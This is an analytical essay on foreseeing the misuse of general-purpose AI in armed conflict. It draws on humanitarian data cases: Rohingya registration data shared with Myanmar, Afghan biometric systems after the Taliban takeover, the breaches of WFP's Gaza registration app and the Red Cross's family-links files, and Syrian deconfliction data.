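# Foreseeing the misuse of general-purpose AI in armed conflict: lessons from humanitarian data protection

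## What has to be foreseen and what counts as foreseeing it

The misuse of general-purpose AI in armed conflict is the newest form of an older problem, in which armed forces, police and armed groups take tools made for ordinary work and use them to find or attack people. Aid agencies faced this problem before AI developers did, because they keep records on people who have enemies, and they have developed written methods for foreseeing it.

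Two such tools are a refugee registration form and a speech-translation service. An aid agency needs the form to know who is in a family and what help they should get. The government that the family fled could use the completed forms as a list of the people who left. Registration data on Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh did reach the government of Myanmar. In Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), one refugee recalled a UN officer asking whether he agreed to his data being shared with Myanmar: "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card".

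Speech translation lets doctors talk to patients whose language they do not speak, and it lets intelligence units read phone calls that nobody has time to listen to. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, cited an Israeli intelligence officer who said that the military transcribes and translates intercepted calls and messages on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and can check the results against its own targeting systems. Fortune reported that Microsoft has since confirmed supplying the military with AI services, including language translation. An officer also described targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. His account is the only source for these mistakes. The military says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check the translations and that AI makes its intelligence more accurate.

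The refugee data came from a registration interview that included a consent question, and the military got its translation as a customer, so neither case required a break-in.

### The terms

General-purpose AI means a model that can do many different tasks and that its developer offers to many kinds of user. The usual example is the large language model behind a chatbot, which can translate a letter, sort documents and write code. This range of uses makes misuse harder to foresee. An aid worker designing a registration form can ask who might want the answer to each question, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no such list, because customers supply the data and choose the task after release.

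Conflict misuse means using a tool built for ordinary purposes to select targets, surveil civilians or support an armed group. The term does not imply that the use is illegal. An army that translates its enemy's calls may be acting lawfully, but the maker of the translation service still has reason to consider this use beforehand, because a mistranslated sentence can get the wrong person killed.

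"Data responsibility" is the aid sector's term for "the safe, ethical and effective management of personal and non-personal data" in an aid operation. This standard definition comes from *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023) by the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), the forum in which UN agencies and other aid organisations agree on common policy. It includes non-personal data, which can also put people in danger. Marelli (2024), in *Data Protection Principles in Humanitarian Action*, part of the Red Cross handbook on data protection, gives the example of an aid organisation that publishes aerial pictures of people fleeing violence and inadvertently reveals how many there are. The data contains no names, but one of the armed parties uses it to find the people and take reprisals.

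An impact assessment is a structured review of how a system could harm people, which staff carry out before the system goes into use. Aid agencies speak of data protection, privacy or data impact assessments. The IASC uses "data impact assessment" as the umbrella term, because a data protection assessment covers only personal data and could miss the aerial pictures. It calls for an assessment of every activity that involves sensitive data, but practice is patchier. The UN humanitarian office's Centre for Humanitarian Data has counted 21 countries where aid workers have adopted at least one of the IASC's recommended actions since 2021. The most common is a protocol on sharing information rather than an assessment of harm.

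Purpose change means using data or a tool for something other than the purpose for which somebody collected or supplied it. Marelli accepts a new use if it is compatible with the old one, which depends on factors such as the link between the two purposes, what the person concerned could reasonably expect, and how the new use might affect them. For example, details that a family gave to get food and shelter may also help an agency plan medical care. But if a family gave details so that an agency could trace a missing relative, passing them to the authorities for an investigation may harm the family. Function creep is a slower kind of purpose change. Privacy International's *Data protection* uses the term for the spread of an identity system into more and more areas of life.

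The idea fits general-purpose AI badly. If a company sells a model for almost any purpose, hardly any use counts as a change of purpose unless the company has ruled it out in writing beforehand.

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of data that seem harmless separately can be combined to identify or locate people. In an invented town near a front line, the clinic posts a list of dialysis sessions that gives no names, only the times and the district each group of patients comes from. Every Tuesday at nine, the list shows four patients from the hills, which an armed group controls. The published bus timetable shows only one bus from the hills arriving before nine, at 8.40. The phone company logs which numbers connect to which mast. An officer of the armed group who obtains all three records looks for numbers that appear near the bus stop at 8.40 every Tuesday and are back in the hills by night.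 Four numbers fit. He now knows who crosses the line each week, roughly where they sleep, and that they are too ill to stop travelling. Someone reviewing the clinic's list alone would have found nothing wrong with it.

Matching works on totals as well as on logs. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data environment mapping to assess the mosaic effect* gives an example from a refugee camp where three residents are 70 or older, every resident of 65 or older is Muslim, and the oldest man is between 60 and 64. The three oldest people in the camp must therefore be Muslim women. Opportunities for such matches are common. The Centre's *Exploring the mosaic effect on HDX datasets* found that 377 of more than 400 datasets shared information with at least one other, although an overlap between two datasets is far from enough to identify a person.

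The harder problem is the data that aid agencies never see. Capotosto (2021) points out in *The mosaic effect* that agencies cannot control what data phone companies and banks generate or pass on. A map of the sector's own datasets leaves out this data and whatever future technology may make of it. General-purpose AI is one such technology. A model that can read notices, timetables and call logs can do the tedious part of piecing them together, which used to take an analyst's time.

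### Why armed conflict differs from ordinary privacy risk

Most privacy work takes for granted that a company holds the data, that the danger is a thief or a careless employee, and that a regulator or a court can protect the person the data describes. In a war much of this is missing. Marelli assumes that the rule of law may not be fully in force and that people may have little or no access to justice.

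When control of territory changes, the records stay where they are. The IASC therefore defines sensitivity in relation to the setting and warns that it may change over time. A bare list of names can be harmless under one authority and put everyone on it at risk of persecution under the next. An honest assessment made in March can be wrong by August even if nobody has changed the system. Marelli tells agencies to revisit the assessment when the project changes or new risks appear, but this helps only if something can still be undone. An agency can delete a field from its own records, but not a copied list or an iris scan in somebody else's database. An assessor in wartime has to consider people who have no access today but may run the office next year.

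Sometimes the person who asks for the data has a legal right to it. Charities are subject to the law of the country where they work, while international organisations such as the International Committee of the Red Cross have immunities that protect their files. *What we don't understand about digital risks in armed conflict* (Rizk and Cordey, 2023) lists access requests to outside service providers alongside hacking and leaks as ways in which humanitarian data gets out, and includes arrest operations and border screening among the uses that follow. Encryption protects data well against thieves but poorly against a valid order to decrypt it. AI companies are in a similar position when the customer is a ministry with a signed contract.

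A person who needs food will accept the form that comes with it, so agreement proves very little. Marelli concludes that agencies will often be unable to rely on consent and should use another legal basis, such as the person's vital interests, which requires the agency to weigh more of the risks itself. In ordinary consumer privacy, much of this burden falls on the user who clicks "accept", but in an aid operation there may be nobody else in a position to foresee a harm that the agency misses. People whose calls an army feeds into a translation service have even less say, since they are not the company's customers and have no form to refuse.

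### When a practice has caught a misuse

A great many documents mention misuse. It is much rarer to find that somebody saw a particular misuse coming and did something about it. A practice, whether an impact assessment, a check on a customer or a test of a model, caught a misuse if all of the following hold:

1. People carried it out before deployment.
2. They named the hostile user and the route to harm.
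3. What they found changed the design, the customer or the decision.

Deployment is when the data or tool comes within reach of someone who could misuse it. For a register, this is the first enrolment. For an AI model, it is the release or, if the developer approves customers one by one, the start of each customer's access. A company that closes an army's account after two years may do a lot of good, but it is reacting to misuse rather than foreseeing it.

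A warning that data might end up in the wrong hands is too vague because it does not identify who might obtain the data or how. The warning does not have to include a proper name. "The security services of the country of origin, by way of a request to the host government" is specific enough for a designer to act on, for example by leaving out a field or keeping the file in another country. Marelli makes much the same demand in risk-management terms, where a threat becomes a risk only when there is a vulnerability to exploit.

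The condition about change is close to the IASC's rule that an agency should redesign or stop an activity if its foreseeable harms outweigh its benefits even after safeguards. Two invented scenarios in the same guidance are good practice for applying the test. In one, an agency wants to use iris scans in a refugee camp where most people belong to a persecuted group from across the border. Its assessment finds the scans proportionate, but the agency still has to consider the foreseeable pressure from national authorities to hand over the biometrics of the whole camp. The risk is raised before the scans begin, and the scenario identifies who might misuse the data and how they would get it. But it ends without any change to the planned scans, so as written it does not meet the condition about change.

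In the other scenario, an armed faction holds up aid convoys and demands monthly lists of the people who receive help. The agencies carry out an assessment and then share the personal data to keep their access and protect their staff. They promise to notify the people on the lists and to adopt safeguards against misuse by the faction. It could hardly be clearer who might misuse the data and how they would get it. Whether this counts as a catch depends on the safeguards. Sharing a shorter list without addresses would change the design, but notifying the families would not, because they still cannot refuse. It is also hard to see how a safeguard could bind a faction that already has the list. The agencies may well have been right to share the data if the alternative was hunger, but they still went ahead with a risk they had foreseen.

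A fair criticism of this strict test is that it gives no credit for protection that needs no foresight. An agency that never asks about religion, or that deletes its files on schedule, protects people from a persecutor nobody had thought of. Such habits may save more people than any prediction. They fall outside the test because they would look the same if nobody had thought about war. They are also harder to copy in general-purpose AI, because a developer that removes a capability to keep it from an army also removes it for hospitals.

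### Averted harms leave little trace

The main weakness of the evidence is that cases become known when harm or exposure comes to light. When an assessment works, the result is a question left off a form or a contract left unsigned, which rarely becomes public. Public cases will therefore be almost entirely failures, however well or badly assessments work in general. Suppose that agencies plan 100 risky projects, that assessments stop or repair 20 of them, and that one in eight of the other 80 goes wrong in public. The record then holds ten cases. If agencies instead plan 200 projects and assessments stop or repair 120, the same failure rate among the remaining 80 again produces ten cases, even though the assessments stopped or repaired 60% of the projects rather than 20%.

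Even the record of failures is incomplete. Rizk and Cordey observe that digital harms may be less visible and less often reported than other harms in war, and that the people affected may not understand them. Someone arrested at a checkpoint, for example, may not learn which database led to the arrest. Because incident records are scarce, Marelli advises that a lack of evidence does not make a risk unlikely, and that a potentially severe harm of unknown likelihood should count as a high risk. The same guidance does not ask agencies to examine every hypothetical danger in depth. That compromise is workable for a registration form, but when a model has an open-ended list of uses, somebody has to decide which dangers are hypothetical, and the public record is a poor guide.

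The nearest thing to a remedy is evidence from before the harm, such as a dated assessment, a written warning or a refusal, though refusals seldom become public. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, in +972 Magazine, reports that OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, direct access to its language model. The army has since used an OpenAI model that it bought through Microsoft's cloud. The refusal came before the unit had access, but it only stopped the unit from getting the model directly from OpenAI. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unknown whether anyone there had a particular harm in mind.

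## Refugee and citizen records that reached a hostile authority: Bangladesh and Afghanistan

Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees who had fled Myanmar's security forces. In August 2021, the Afghan government collapsed and the Taliban took over the ministries in Kabul that had kept records on the soldiers and police the Taliban had spent years fighting. Nobody needed to break into a computer in either case.

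Armies, ministries and a court ran the Afghan systems to vet, identify and pay people, not to deliver aid. The systems are therefore a poor guide to how aid agencies behave, but a good guide to what can happen to sensitive records when a new authority takes over the office that holds them.

### How the Rohingya register came about

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, which effectively denies them citizenship. More than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh in 2017. That year Bangladesh registered the new arrivals itself, collecting biometrics such as fingerprints, and worked with the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, to count families.

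Bangladesh and Myanmar were planning to send refugees back before the joint register was created. In November 2017 they agreed that Bangladesh would vet refugees before Myanmar checked who could return. Human Rights Watch found that a further agreement between them included a form asking for extensive personal details, and provided that data from UN agencies "may be used for reference, as and when necessary". UNHCR signed a data-sharing memorandum with Bangladesh in January 2018. A month later Bangladesh sent Myanmar a first list of 8,032 names, of which Myanmar approved 374, according to *Myanmar Approves Fewer Than 400 Rohingya Refugees For First Round of Repatriations*.

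The joint registration began only then, in the Teknaf area in June 2018, according to UNHCR's *Bangladesh Refugee Emergency Factsheet* (2019). Staff asked each family about its members, place of origin and relatives abroad, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Refugees over 12 received an identity card, the Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other help. By UNHCR's account, staff asked two consent questions in the same interview: whether UNHCR could share the family's data with aid partners in Bangladesh, and whether the data could go to Myanmar so that its government could assess the family's right to return.

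Bangladesh had already registered the refugees itself, but according to an independent evaluation that UNHCR published in December 2018, the lists for Myanmar would need details of origin and family composition that this first registration had not gathered. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had no role in drawing up the lists, and that from 2019 onwards the names and other data on them came from non-digital copies of what the joint exercise had collected, such as images of thumbprints. The data thus moved from UNHCR to Bangladesh and then from Bangladesh to Myanmar, and UNHCR had direct control only over the first transfer.

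### What the refugees knew, and the assessment that UNHCR did not make

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees between September 2020 and March 2021, and also spoke to 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers who had watched or taken part in the registration. UNHCR replied to its findings in May 2021. The inquiry was small, and the refugees interviewed had more reason than most to feel misled, since 21 of the 24 had found themselves on lists of people whom Myanmar had cleared for return.

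All but one of the 24 said that staff told them to register for the Smart Card and did not mention sharing data with Myanmar. Three of them learned afterwards that their data might be used for repatriation. One man checked his receipt back at his tent and found the box about Myanmar ticked "yes", though he said nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one man who remembered the question felt he could not refuse because he needed the card.

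UNHCR rejected this account. In its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), the agency said that staff had asked about Myanmar separately and expressly, had counselled refugees in their own languages, and had confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature. It said families who refused still got the same services. UNHCR also told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority had agreed, but it did not say how many had refused. That number would have been useful because some Rohingya were protesting against the registration at the time, partly for fear of forced return, so one would expect a good many refusals if refusing had been easy.

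Twenty-four interviews are too few to show how often staff skipped the question among several hundred thousand people. But some of the evidence does not depend on anyone's memory. Human Rights Watch saw the English-only receipt, and UNHCR spoke publicly about the exercise in 2018. That September, one of its registration officers said on a Rohingya community radio programme that the Smart Card had no connection with repatriation, but also that Bangladesh would give Myanmar some limited information about who people were and which village they came from. In November an official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later complained that Reuters had quoted this selectively, and said its staff had always separated a check on eligibility from any actual return. That distinction is real, but it is a lot to expect someone registering for a ration card to grasp it.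 UNHCR conceded that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases.

UNHCR policy required a data protection impact assessment before the agency entered such an arrangement. Staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not done a "full-fledged" one, but they had made several risk assessments before signing the memorandum. These covered the data protection clauses, consent, the need for UNHCR's written permission before disclosure, limits on use and the format of the data, and weighed the risks against the refugees' right to return. Human Rights Watch found no sign that staff had considered that Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back to Myanmar in 1978 and again between 1992 and 1997, with UNHCR involved both times.

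There was also a case for sharing the data, because most Rohingya have no papers proving that they come from Myanmar, and a state that denies they belong there will not readmit them without some record. In August 2026 Myanmar's government announced that it accepted 308,797 people on Bangladesh's list as former residents of Rakhine (ABC News, *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation*, 2026). This is a considerable admission from a government that calls the Rohingya "Bengalis", and it may help them one day. But it does not explain why the data had to be shared while UNHCR itself thought return unsafe, or why refugees had to be asked about sharing it at the desk that issued their cards. Human Rights Watch recommended a separate exercise for repatriation, with a strict barrier between the databases.

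### Harm on record and harm still feared

All 21 refugees who found their names on the cleared lists left their huts and hid in other camps. One said that Bangladeshi security forces had threatened to bulldoze the family's hut. An aid worker said that camp leaders tried and failed to round up the first group and put them on buses in November 2018. So the lists did harm before anyone crossed the border, but it is less certain how much of that harm depended on UNHCR's data. Human Rights Watch traces 12 of the 21 people to lists from 2019, which Bangladesh built from the joint registration, but the attempt to bus refugees came earlier.

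Nobody had been forced back by the time of the inquiry. ARY News' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh* (2026) cites Myanmar's statement that the return arrangements of 2018 and 2019 produced no returnees. UNHCR said in 2021 that its staff had monitored the effects of the data sharing and identified no harm. That is hard to reconcile with families being in hiding, unless UNHCR counted only harm that followed a return.

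Refugees feared worse and expected fenced camps, identity cards that would mark them as non-citizens, or arrest. One man suspected a trap when he learned that his name was on a Myanmar government list of suspected members of a Rohingya armed group and that Myanmar had also cleared him to return.

Figures from August 2026 make that fear more plausible. By the end of July, Myanmar had checked 426,545 of the 828,824 people on the list. It could not verify 113,507 of them, and it accused 4,241 of involvement in what it called terrorist activities. Outsiders cannot test these accusations, and the list may not have been Myanmar's only source for them. But Myanmar is now also using a check on where people used to live to identify those it regards as enemies, which is a clear change of purpose.

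The recipient of the lists also changed after Bangladesh sent them. In February 2021 Myanmar's army, which had driven the Rohingya out in 2017, overthrew the elected government, and nobody could then get the lists back.

### The arrangement with Bangladesh in 2026

The joint database held records on 1,189,213 people in March 2026, according to UNHCR's *Quarterly Protection & Solutions Report* (2026). Under a new arrangement due to start that year, seven Bangladeshi bodies will be able to access the refugees' data through a database developed by the state's computer council. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists these as the foreign, home and disaster ministries, the refugee commissioner, the passport department, the Election Commission and the telecoms regulator. UNHCR stresses that it will share no new categories of data, but this does not address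 any danger that comes from who can see the data.

The Election Commission wants the data to keep refugees off the voter roll. In August 2025, bdnews24.com reported that UNHCR had still not given the commission access, five months after an agreement to do so (*EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'*, 2025). The telecoms regulator's access is tied to a plan to let refugees buy SIM cards legally. Many refugees will welcome the plan, but it also links their registered names to phone numbers. An official with both the registration data and phone location records could track a named refugee from mast to mast, much as the officer in the invented front-line town tracked the dialysis patients.

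UNHCR warns that refugees who refuse to let it process their data may lose their registration, and with it protection and aid. In 2025 around 300 to 400 Rohingya families in Bangladesh, many of whom had been in the camps since the early 1990s, lost their food rations and cooking fuel after declining fingerprints and iris scans. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reported that the families worried about the data reaching Bangladeshi or Myanmar authorities. UNHCR answered that biometrics prevent fraud and maintain donors' confidence. It also said the families could still use health care and schools, but a camp representative said clinics had turned people away.

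UNHCR also tells refugees in its *Privacy Notice* that neither it nor Bangladesh will give their data to Myanmar unless UNHCR judges conditions fit for return and the person has made an informed decision to go. UNHCR describes this commitment as part of the 2018 memorandum. But Bangladesh sent its lists while the memorandum was in force and UNHCR was saying that conditions were not fit. Either the memorandum was looser than the notice suggests or it was not binding in practice. Outsiders cannot tell which, because UNHCR said it could not release the text without Bangladesh's permission, and Bangladesh had not answered Human Rights Watch's request for a copy.

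An assurance from Bangladesh is now the main safeguard keeping the data from Myanmar. Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list* quotes UNHCR's 2025 statement that it "does not share Rohingya refugees' biometric data" with Myanmar. Even if true, that statement does not cover whether Bangladesh shares the data.

### The Afghan systems

In Afghanistan, it is unclear whether the Taliban obtained usable data. The fullest inquiry, Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (March 2022), covers six systems. Its researchers spoke to 12 Afghans who knew the systems well, six of them judges, and to five foreign researchers, three UN staff members and two US officers.

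| System | Who ran it, and for what | Taliban access, as of March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ABIS | US military, from 2004, to identify security risks and people working for the US | Captured some handheld devices; no proof of access to the central database |
| AABIS | Afghan government, from 2009, to keep criminals and Taliban members out of the army and police | Unknown |
| APPS | Interior and defence ministries, with US money, to manage and pay soldiers and police | Accounts conflict |
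| Intelligence agency payroll | National Directorate of Security | A former official said that the Taliban had seized equipment; unverified |
| Supreme Court payroll | The court, to pay judges | Judges believed so, on circumstantial evidence |
| e-Tazkira | Communications ministry, to issue national identity cards | The Taliban control the government; no confirmed use against an individual |

The American database held at least 2.5 million records on people in Afghanistan. The Pentagon at one point aimed to cover 80% of the population, and a US military handbook told commanders to enrol everyone living in their area. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* lists people on file who were not suspects, including applicants for jobs on American bases and recipients of microloans, so the military system also covered people involved in ordinary development work.

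Soldiers collected much of this data with a handheld scanner called HIIDE, which takes iris scans, fingerprints and photographs. Early models stored much of the data on an internal drive. Newer ones relied more on a network connection but still stored profiles of people who worked on local US projects. Two US military sources told Human Rights Watch that either kind could hold several thousand profiles, each naming the US agency the person had worked for.

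The Afghan payroll systems collected more personal data over time. In 2007 the UN Development Programme set up a police payroll system that held names, fathers' and grandfathers' names, ranks and bank details. Its successor, APPS, which the US Defense Department paid for, also recorded home addresses, ethnicity, religion, relatives' personal details, and two character witnesses with their family ties. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw its forces, which the Afghan government depended on, by May 2021. APPS took in fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from AABIS in early 2021, about three months before that deadline.

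### What the Taliban are known to have used

The Intercept reported in August 2021 that the Taliban had seized HIIDE devices, citing a US special operations command official and three former military personnel. It was unclear how much of the database this exposed. One special operations veteran thought that the Taliban might lack the tools to read the data but that Pakistan's intelligence service had them.

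The strongest piece of evidence comes from a former Afghan army commander who had trained with the Americans. In November 2021 the Taliban held him for 12 days, took his fingerprints and scanned his eyes with a device he recognised as a HIIDE. They told him they would kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military. It found no match, and they let him go.

This shows that the Taliban had a working scanner and meant to use it, but it is weak evidence that they had the data. A man with his career should have been in AABIS, so if his record was complete, the failed match suggests that his captors could not search that system. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* drew a similar conclusion and raised the possibility that somebody had prevented misuse of the data.

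The judges' evidence points the other way. One judge, known for her work on domestic violence, fled before Taliban members searched her home. They then went to her mother's house, an address that the judge said appeared only in the Supreme Court's system. Other judges relayed a report from an online group that the Taliban had arrested a colleague at a passport office after his fingerprints revealed his profession. The first account is suggestive, though a neighbour could have known where the judge's mother lived, and the second is hearsay.

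Witnesses disagree about whether the Taliban gained access to APPS. A former official who had worked on collecting the biometrics told a journalist that they had. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that technology officers in both ministries and a senior employee of the Afghan contractor all described losing access a week before Kabul fell and believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country. The US government gave no substantive answer. A Taliban brigade commander boasted to a news site that his men were using the scanners to tap ministry systems, but such a boast can frighten people into giving themselves up even if the scanners don't work.

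Human Rights Watch documented 47 former members of the security forces whom the Taliban killed or forcibly disappeared between mid-August and the end of October 2021, and the UN had credible allegations of at least 130 killings of former members or their relatives. Neither figure shows whether the Taliban used databases to find the victims. The commander also saw fighters at checkpoints comparing faces with lists of names and photographs, which doesn't require biometrics.

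Earlier, in 2016 and 2017, journalists reported that Taliban fighters had stopped buses, scanned the passengers and executed those they identified as members of the security forces. Nobody has established where the data came from. Privacy International also cites reports that the Taliban had breached the security forces' biometric system and used it to track people in Kunduz province. If so, ordinary security would have helped. The bus checks, about four years before the payroll took in its biometrics, should have left no doubt about what the Taliban would do with a scanner.

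### Access without a break-in

UNHCR's 2021 statement lists measures against accidental loss, unauthorised access and unauthorised alteration. These precautions are sensible, but they don't prevent misuse by an authorised recipient. Bangladesh was a partner of UNHCR under one signed memorandum and of Myanmar under another.

When the Taliban took over government offices in Kabul, they also gained authority over the data held there. A UN Development Programme employee said, "All of this data belongs to the Afghan government", which now meant the Taliban. If a system still needed someone to open it, they could threaten that person. A judge said that the Taliban had ordered a court administrator to hand over a password for the criminal case files. According to someone familiar with another of the systems, they detained two senior employees to make a company keep it running, but the company refused.

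Leaving out a field helps protect people whether records are transferred or seized. With seizure, it also matters where copies are physically kept and whether anyone can erase them remotely. Human Rights Watch asked the builders of the Afghan systems to disclose whether they had any way to wipe those systems.

The Rohingya register comes closer to passing the three-part test than its reputation suggests. UNHCR assessed risks before the first joint enrolment, so the timing was right. The receipt named Myanmar, and the memorandum with Bangladesh set out the route. But the assessments seem to have treated Myanmar as the office that would confirm a right, not as the state these people had just fled. The danger was known at the time. In *The UN’s refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls having warned of it in 2017. The assessments did lead UNHCR to write safeguards into the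 agreement, but none of them kept the data from Myanmar, so this case does not count as a catch.

Nothing comparable is on record for Afghanistan. Privacy International says the Pentagon developed its biometric programme without first assessing the effect on human rights. A former army intelligence officer told The Intercept of the scanners, "I don't think anyone ever thought about data privacy". Donors gave Human Rights Watch no substantive account of any assessment of the identity cards. President Ashraf Ghani ordered a technical review of the card system in 2015, after the project had begun, but the concerns Human Rights Watch lists from it are about data security, connectivity and testing, not capture by the Taliban. The European Union stopped funding the cards in 2016 because they would show ethnicity, but the reported reason did not involve a hostile user, and the system went on to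 record ethnicity anyway.

Some of the people who had to enrol considered how their records might be misused. A former deputy commander in the armed forces registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five of the six judges concealed their profession for fear that the Taliban would one day read the file. They identified the hostile user, foresaw how it could get the records and changed what went into them. The available evidence does not show that the funders did as much. Concealment worked only where clerks wrote down whatever applicants told them, so judges could not hide their profession from the Supreme Court's payroll office.

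What happened to the Afghan servers and scanners also has a parallel in general-purpose AI. If the Americans did pull the APPS servers, they protected people late, but before the Taliban arrived, because they still controlled the machines. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can likewise cut off a customer who turns out to be dangerous. An open-weight model is more like a captured scanner with profiles stored on its internal drive, which anyone who holds it can use. Control of the servers protects people only if the owner is willing to use it. UNHCR held the Rohingya data in its own system throughout, but shared it with a partner it did not want to cut off.

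## Data stolen from aid agencies and locations shared with warring parties

On 14 May 2026 intruders broke into the app through which people in Gaza register for help from the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency. Four years earlier, the Red Cross had found that hackers had gained access to its files on missing people. Protection against outsiders mattered in both cases, though it would not have helped the Rohingya. In Syria, aid groups themselves told the warring parties where their hospitals were, hoping that this would stop anyone from bombing them.

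### The Gaza breach

Displaced families use the system, which WFP calls the Self-Registration Application, to sign up for food and cash. WFP urges them to update their details whenever they move or their household changes. Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), a statement signed by 16 organisations and academics, lists the details they are asked to enter: names, dates of birth, phone numbers, marital status, pregnancies, disabilities and relatives' ID numbers. They are also asked where they are now, how often they have moved since October 2023 and when they last moved.

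The intruders may not have obtained all of this. Antoniuk reported in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that the exposed data included names, ID numbers, phone numbers and location details such as the neighbourhood. WFP has not confirmed that health details or records of families' past moves were stolen.

WFP told the news outlet The New Humanitarian that the breach exposed data on about 600,000 households, but did not say how many people that included. Access Now expects the total to run into millions because applicants must enter the name and ID number of every household member. Gaza has about two million inhabitants, and WFP says that just over two million people there have registered remotely. The breach may therefore have exposed data on almost everyone in Gaza.

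WFP told recipients about the breach in a Telegram message on 31 May, 17 days after it happened. On 2 June it said it had suspended the app while it strengthened security. But a spokesperson said that WFP had taken "immediate action to shut down the platform", so it is unclear whether the app kept collecting data after the breach. A family that hears early can change its phone number or warn relatives about callers who quote their ID numbers to sound official, but it can do much less if its neighbourhood has been leaked.

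The most damaging claim comes from a whistleblower's account in The New Humanitarian, which Access Now relays. By this account, an independent expert warned WFP about vulnerabilities that had come to light two days before the breach. Staff passed the warning to headquarters and were told that the problem was solved. The intruders got in the day staff passed on the warning, and nobody noticed for another day or two. By 31 May, WFP had still not assessed the risk to people in Gaza.

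WFP's public statements do not flatly contradict this, since an agency can shut a platform down as soon as it discovers a breach and still have missed a chance to prevent it. But the events are so close together that it matters exactly what the expert reported, and to whom. Two days is enough time to take a system offline, but very little to repair one on which most of a hungry population depends.

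WFP said it was unaware of any "misuse or exploitation" of the data. Access Now questioned that assessment. No one has publicly identified who was behind the intrusion, and WFP has not said publicly how they got in.

Access Now describes the exposed records as exactly the kind of information Israel uses for targeting, which it says depends on AI, cloud computing and mass surveillance. There is no public evidence that Israel has the data. Israel would learn little from some of it, since it has long controlled the population registry behind Palestinian ID numbers. A current phone number tied to a named family and its latest neighbourhood would be more useful, because repeated displacement has made older addresses out of date. An intelligence unit that already transcribes intercepted calls by machine could use these records to link a voice on a call to a household. Even the names and ID numbers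 might be new to Palestinian armed groups, or to fraudsters posing as aid workers.

Some of the data is probably also wrong. WFP lists "location misrepresentation" among the faults of its existing web platform. Someone who gives a false neighbourhood in the hope of getting aid could be recorded as living in a place where an army is looking for somebody else.

By WFP's figures, the app's remote registration cut the cost per household from $12 to $0.50 and saved $9.4 million, which went to food and other essentials. It also spared families a journey and a long queue. WFP's *Palestine Emergency Response External Situation Report 64* (2025) gives 2,339 reported deaths in Gaza among aid seekers near militarised distribution sites and along convoy routes in a little over three months. Remote registration would not have saved these people, who were trying to get food, but the danger helps to explain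 why an agency would want fewer people queuing. WFP's published savings do not include the cost of a breach.

Israel also openly asks aid organisations for data. Registration rules it introduced in 2025 require international charities to disclose extensive information, which some charities say could endanger their staff, Action News Jax reported.

### The Red Cross breach

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies run Restoring Family Links, a programme that helps people find relatives they have lost contact with because of war, disaster or migration. In January 2022 the ICRC announced that hackers had accessed data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their families and people in detention. At least 60 national societies had collected the data. Those responsible for a disappearance could use such data to identify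 the people searching for the victim.

The ICRC dated the break-in to 9 November 2021. According to The Record's *Red Cross blames hack on Zoho vulnerability, suspects APT attack*, the hackers bypassed the login by exploiting a flaw in a password and login tool made by the software company Zoho. They then installed web shells, small programs that let an outsider run commands on a server. From there they moved across the network and captured administrators' credentials, which allowed them to pose as those administrators.

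Zoho had released a patch in September 2021, and US authorities had warned that month that attackers were already using the flaw. The Red Cross acknowledged that it had not applied the patch in time.

The hackers had designed most of their files to get past the ICRC's anti-malware software. In a statement that HSToday reprinted, the ICRC said it detected the break-in only when it installed more advanced monitoring as part of a planned upgrade. A security company working for the ICRC noticed an anomaly within 70 days of it, and on 18 January the ICRC established that the hackers had had access to the data. It published the news the next day. WFP seems to have found its intruders much sooner, within a day or two if the whistleblower is right, but then took about two weeks to tell the people affected.

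The ICRC said at first that it had no indication of who was responsible, or that anyone had leaked or shared the data. It later came to suspect an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled and patient group that often works for a state. The tailor-made files are consistent with that suspicion, but it does not establish which state, if any, wanted the records, or whether the hackers took them to get the names. The ICRC publicly appealed to the hackers not to share, sell, leak or use the data.

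Before bringing its systems back into use, the ICRC added two-factor login and new threat detection software, and had outside specialists test the systems by trying to break in. The Red Cross also had to contact people in many countries, some with no fixed address, by phone, by letter and in some places in person. The new security measures make another break-in harder, but a successful intruder could still learn just as much, because that depends on what data the programme collects and how long it keeps them. The programme can cut back only so far, because it cannot trace a missing person without their name and the place where their family last saw them.

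The ICRC has since asked governments to help address the problem. In *Humanitarian data and digital infrastructures must be protected against digital threats*, a statement to a UN working group, it warned of a growing threat of cyber operations against aid organisations and asked states to protect them online as they do offline.

### Hospital coordinates in Syria

Since 2014 the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, has run a system for telling the parties to the Syrian war where aid work is going on. OCHA called it a "humanitarian deconfliction mechanism", borrowing the military term for keeping forces from hitting unintended targets. Any aid organisation could choose to take part by emailing OCHA a completed template. There was one template for fixed sites, such as hospitals, and another for convoys and other movements. Without checking or changing the information, OCHA passed it to Russia, Turkey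 and the US-led coalition. Russia was the Syrian government's main ally, and from September 2015 it was itself bombing opposition-held areas.

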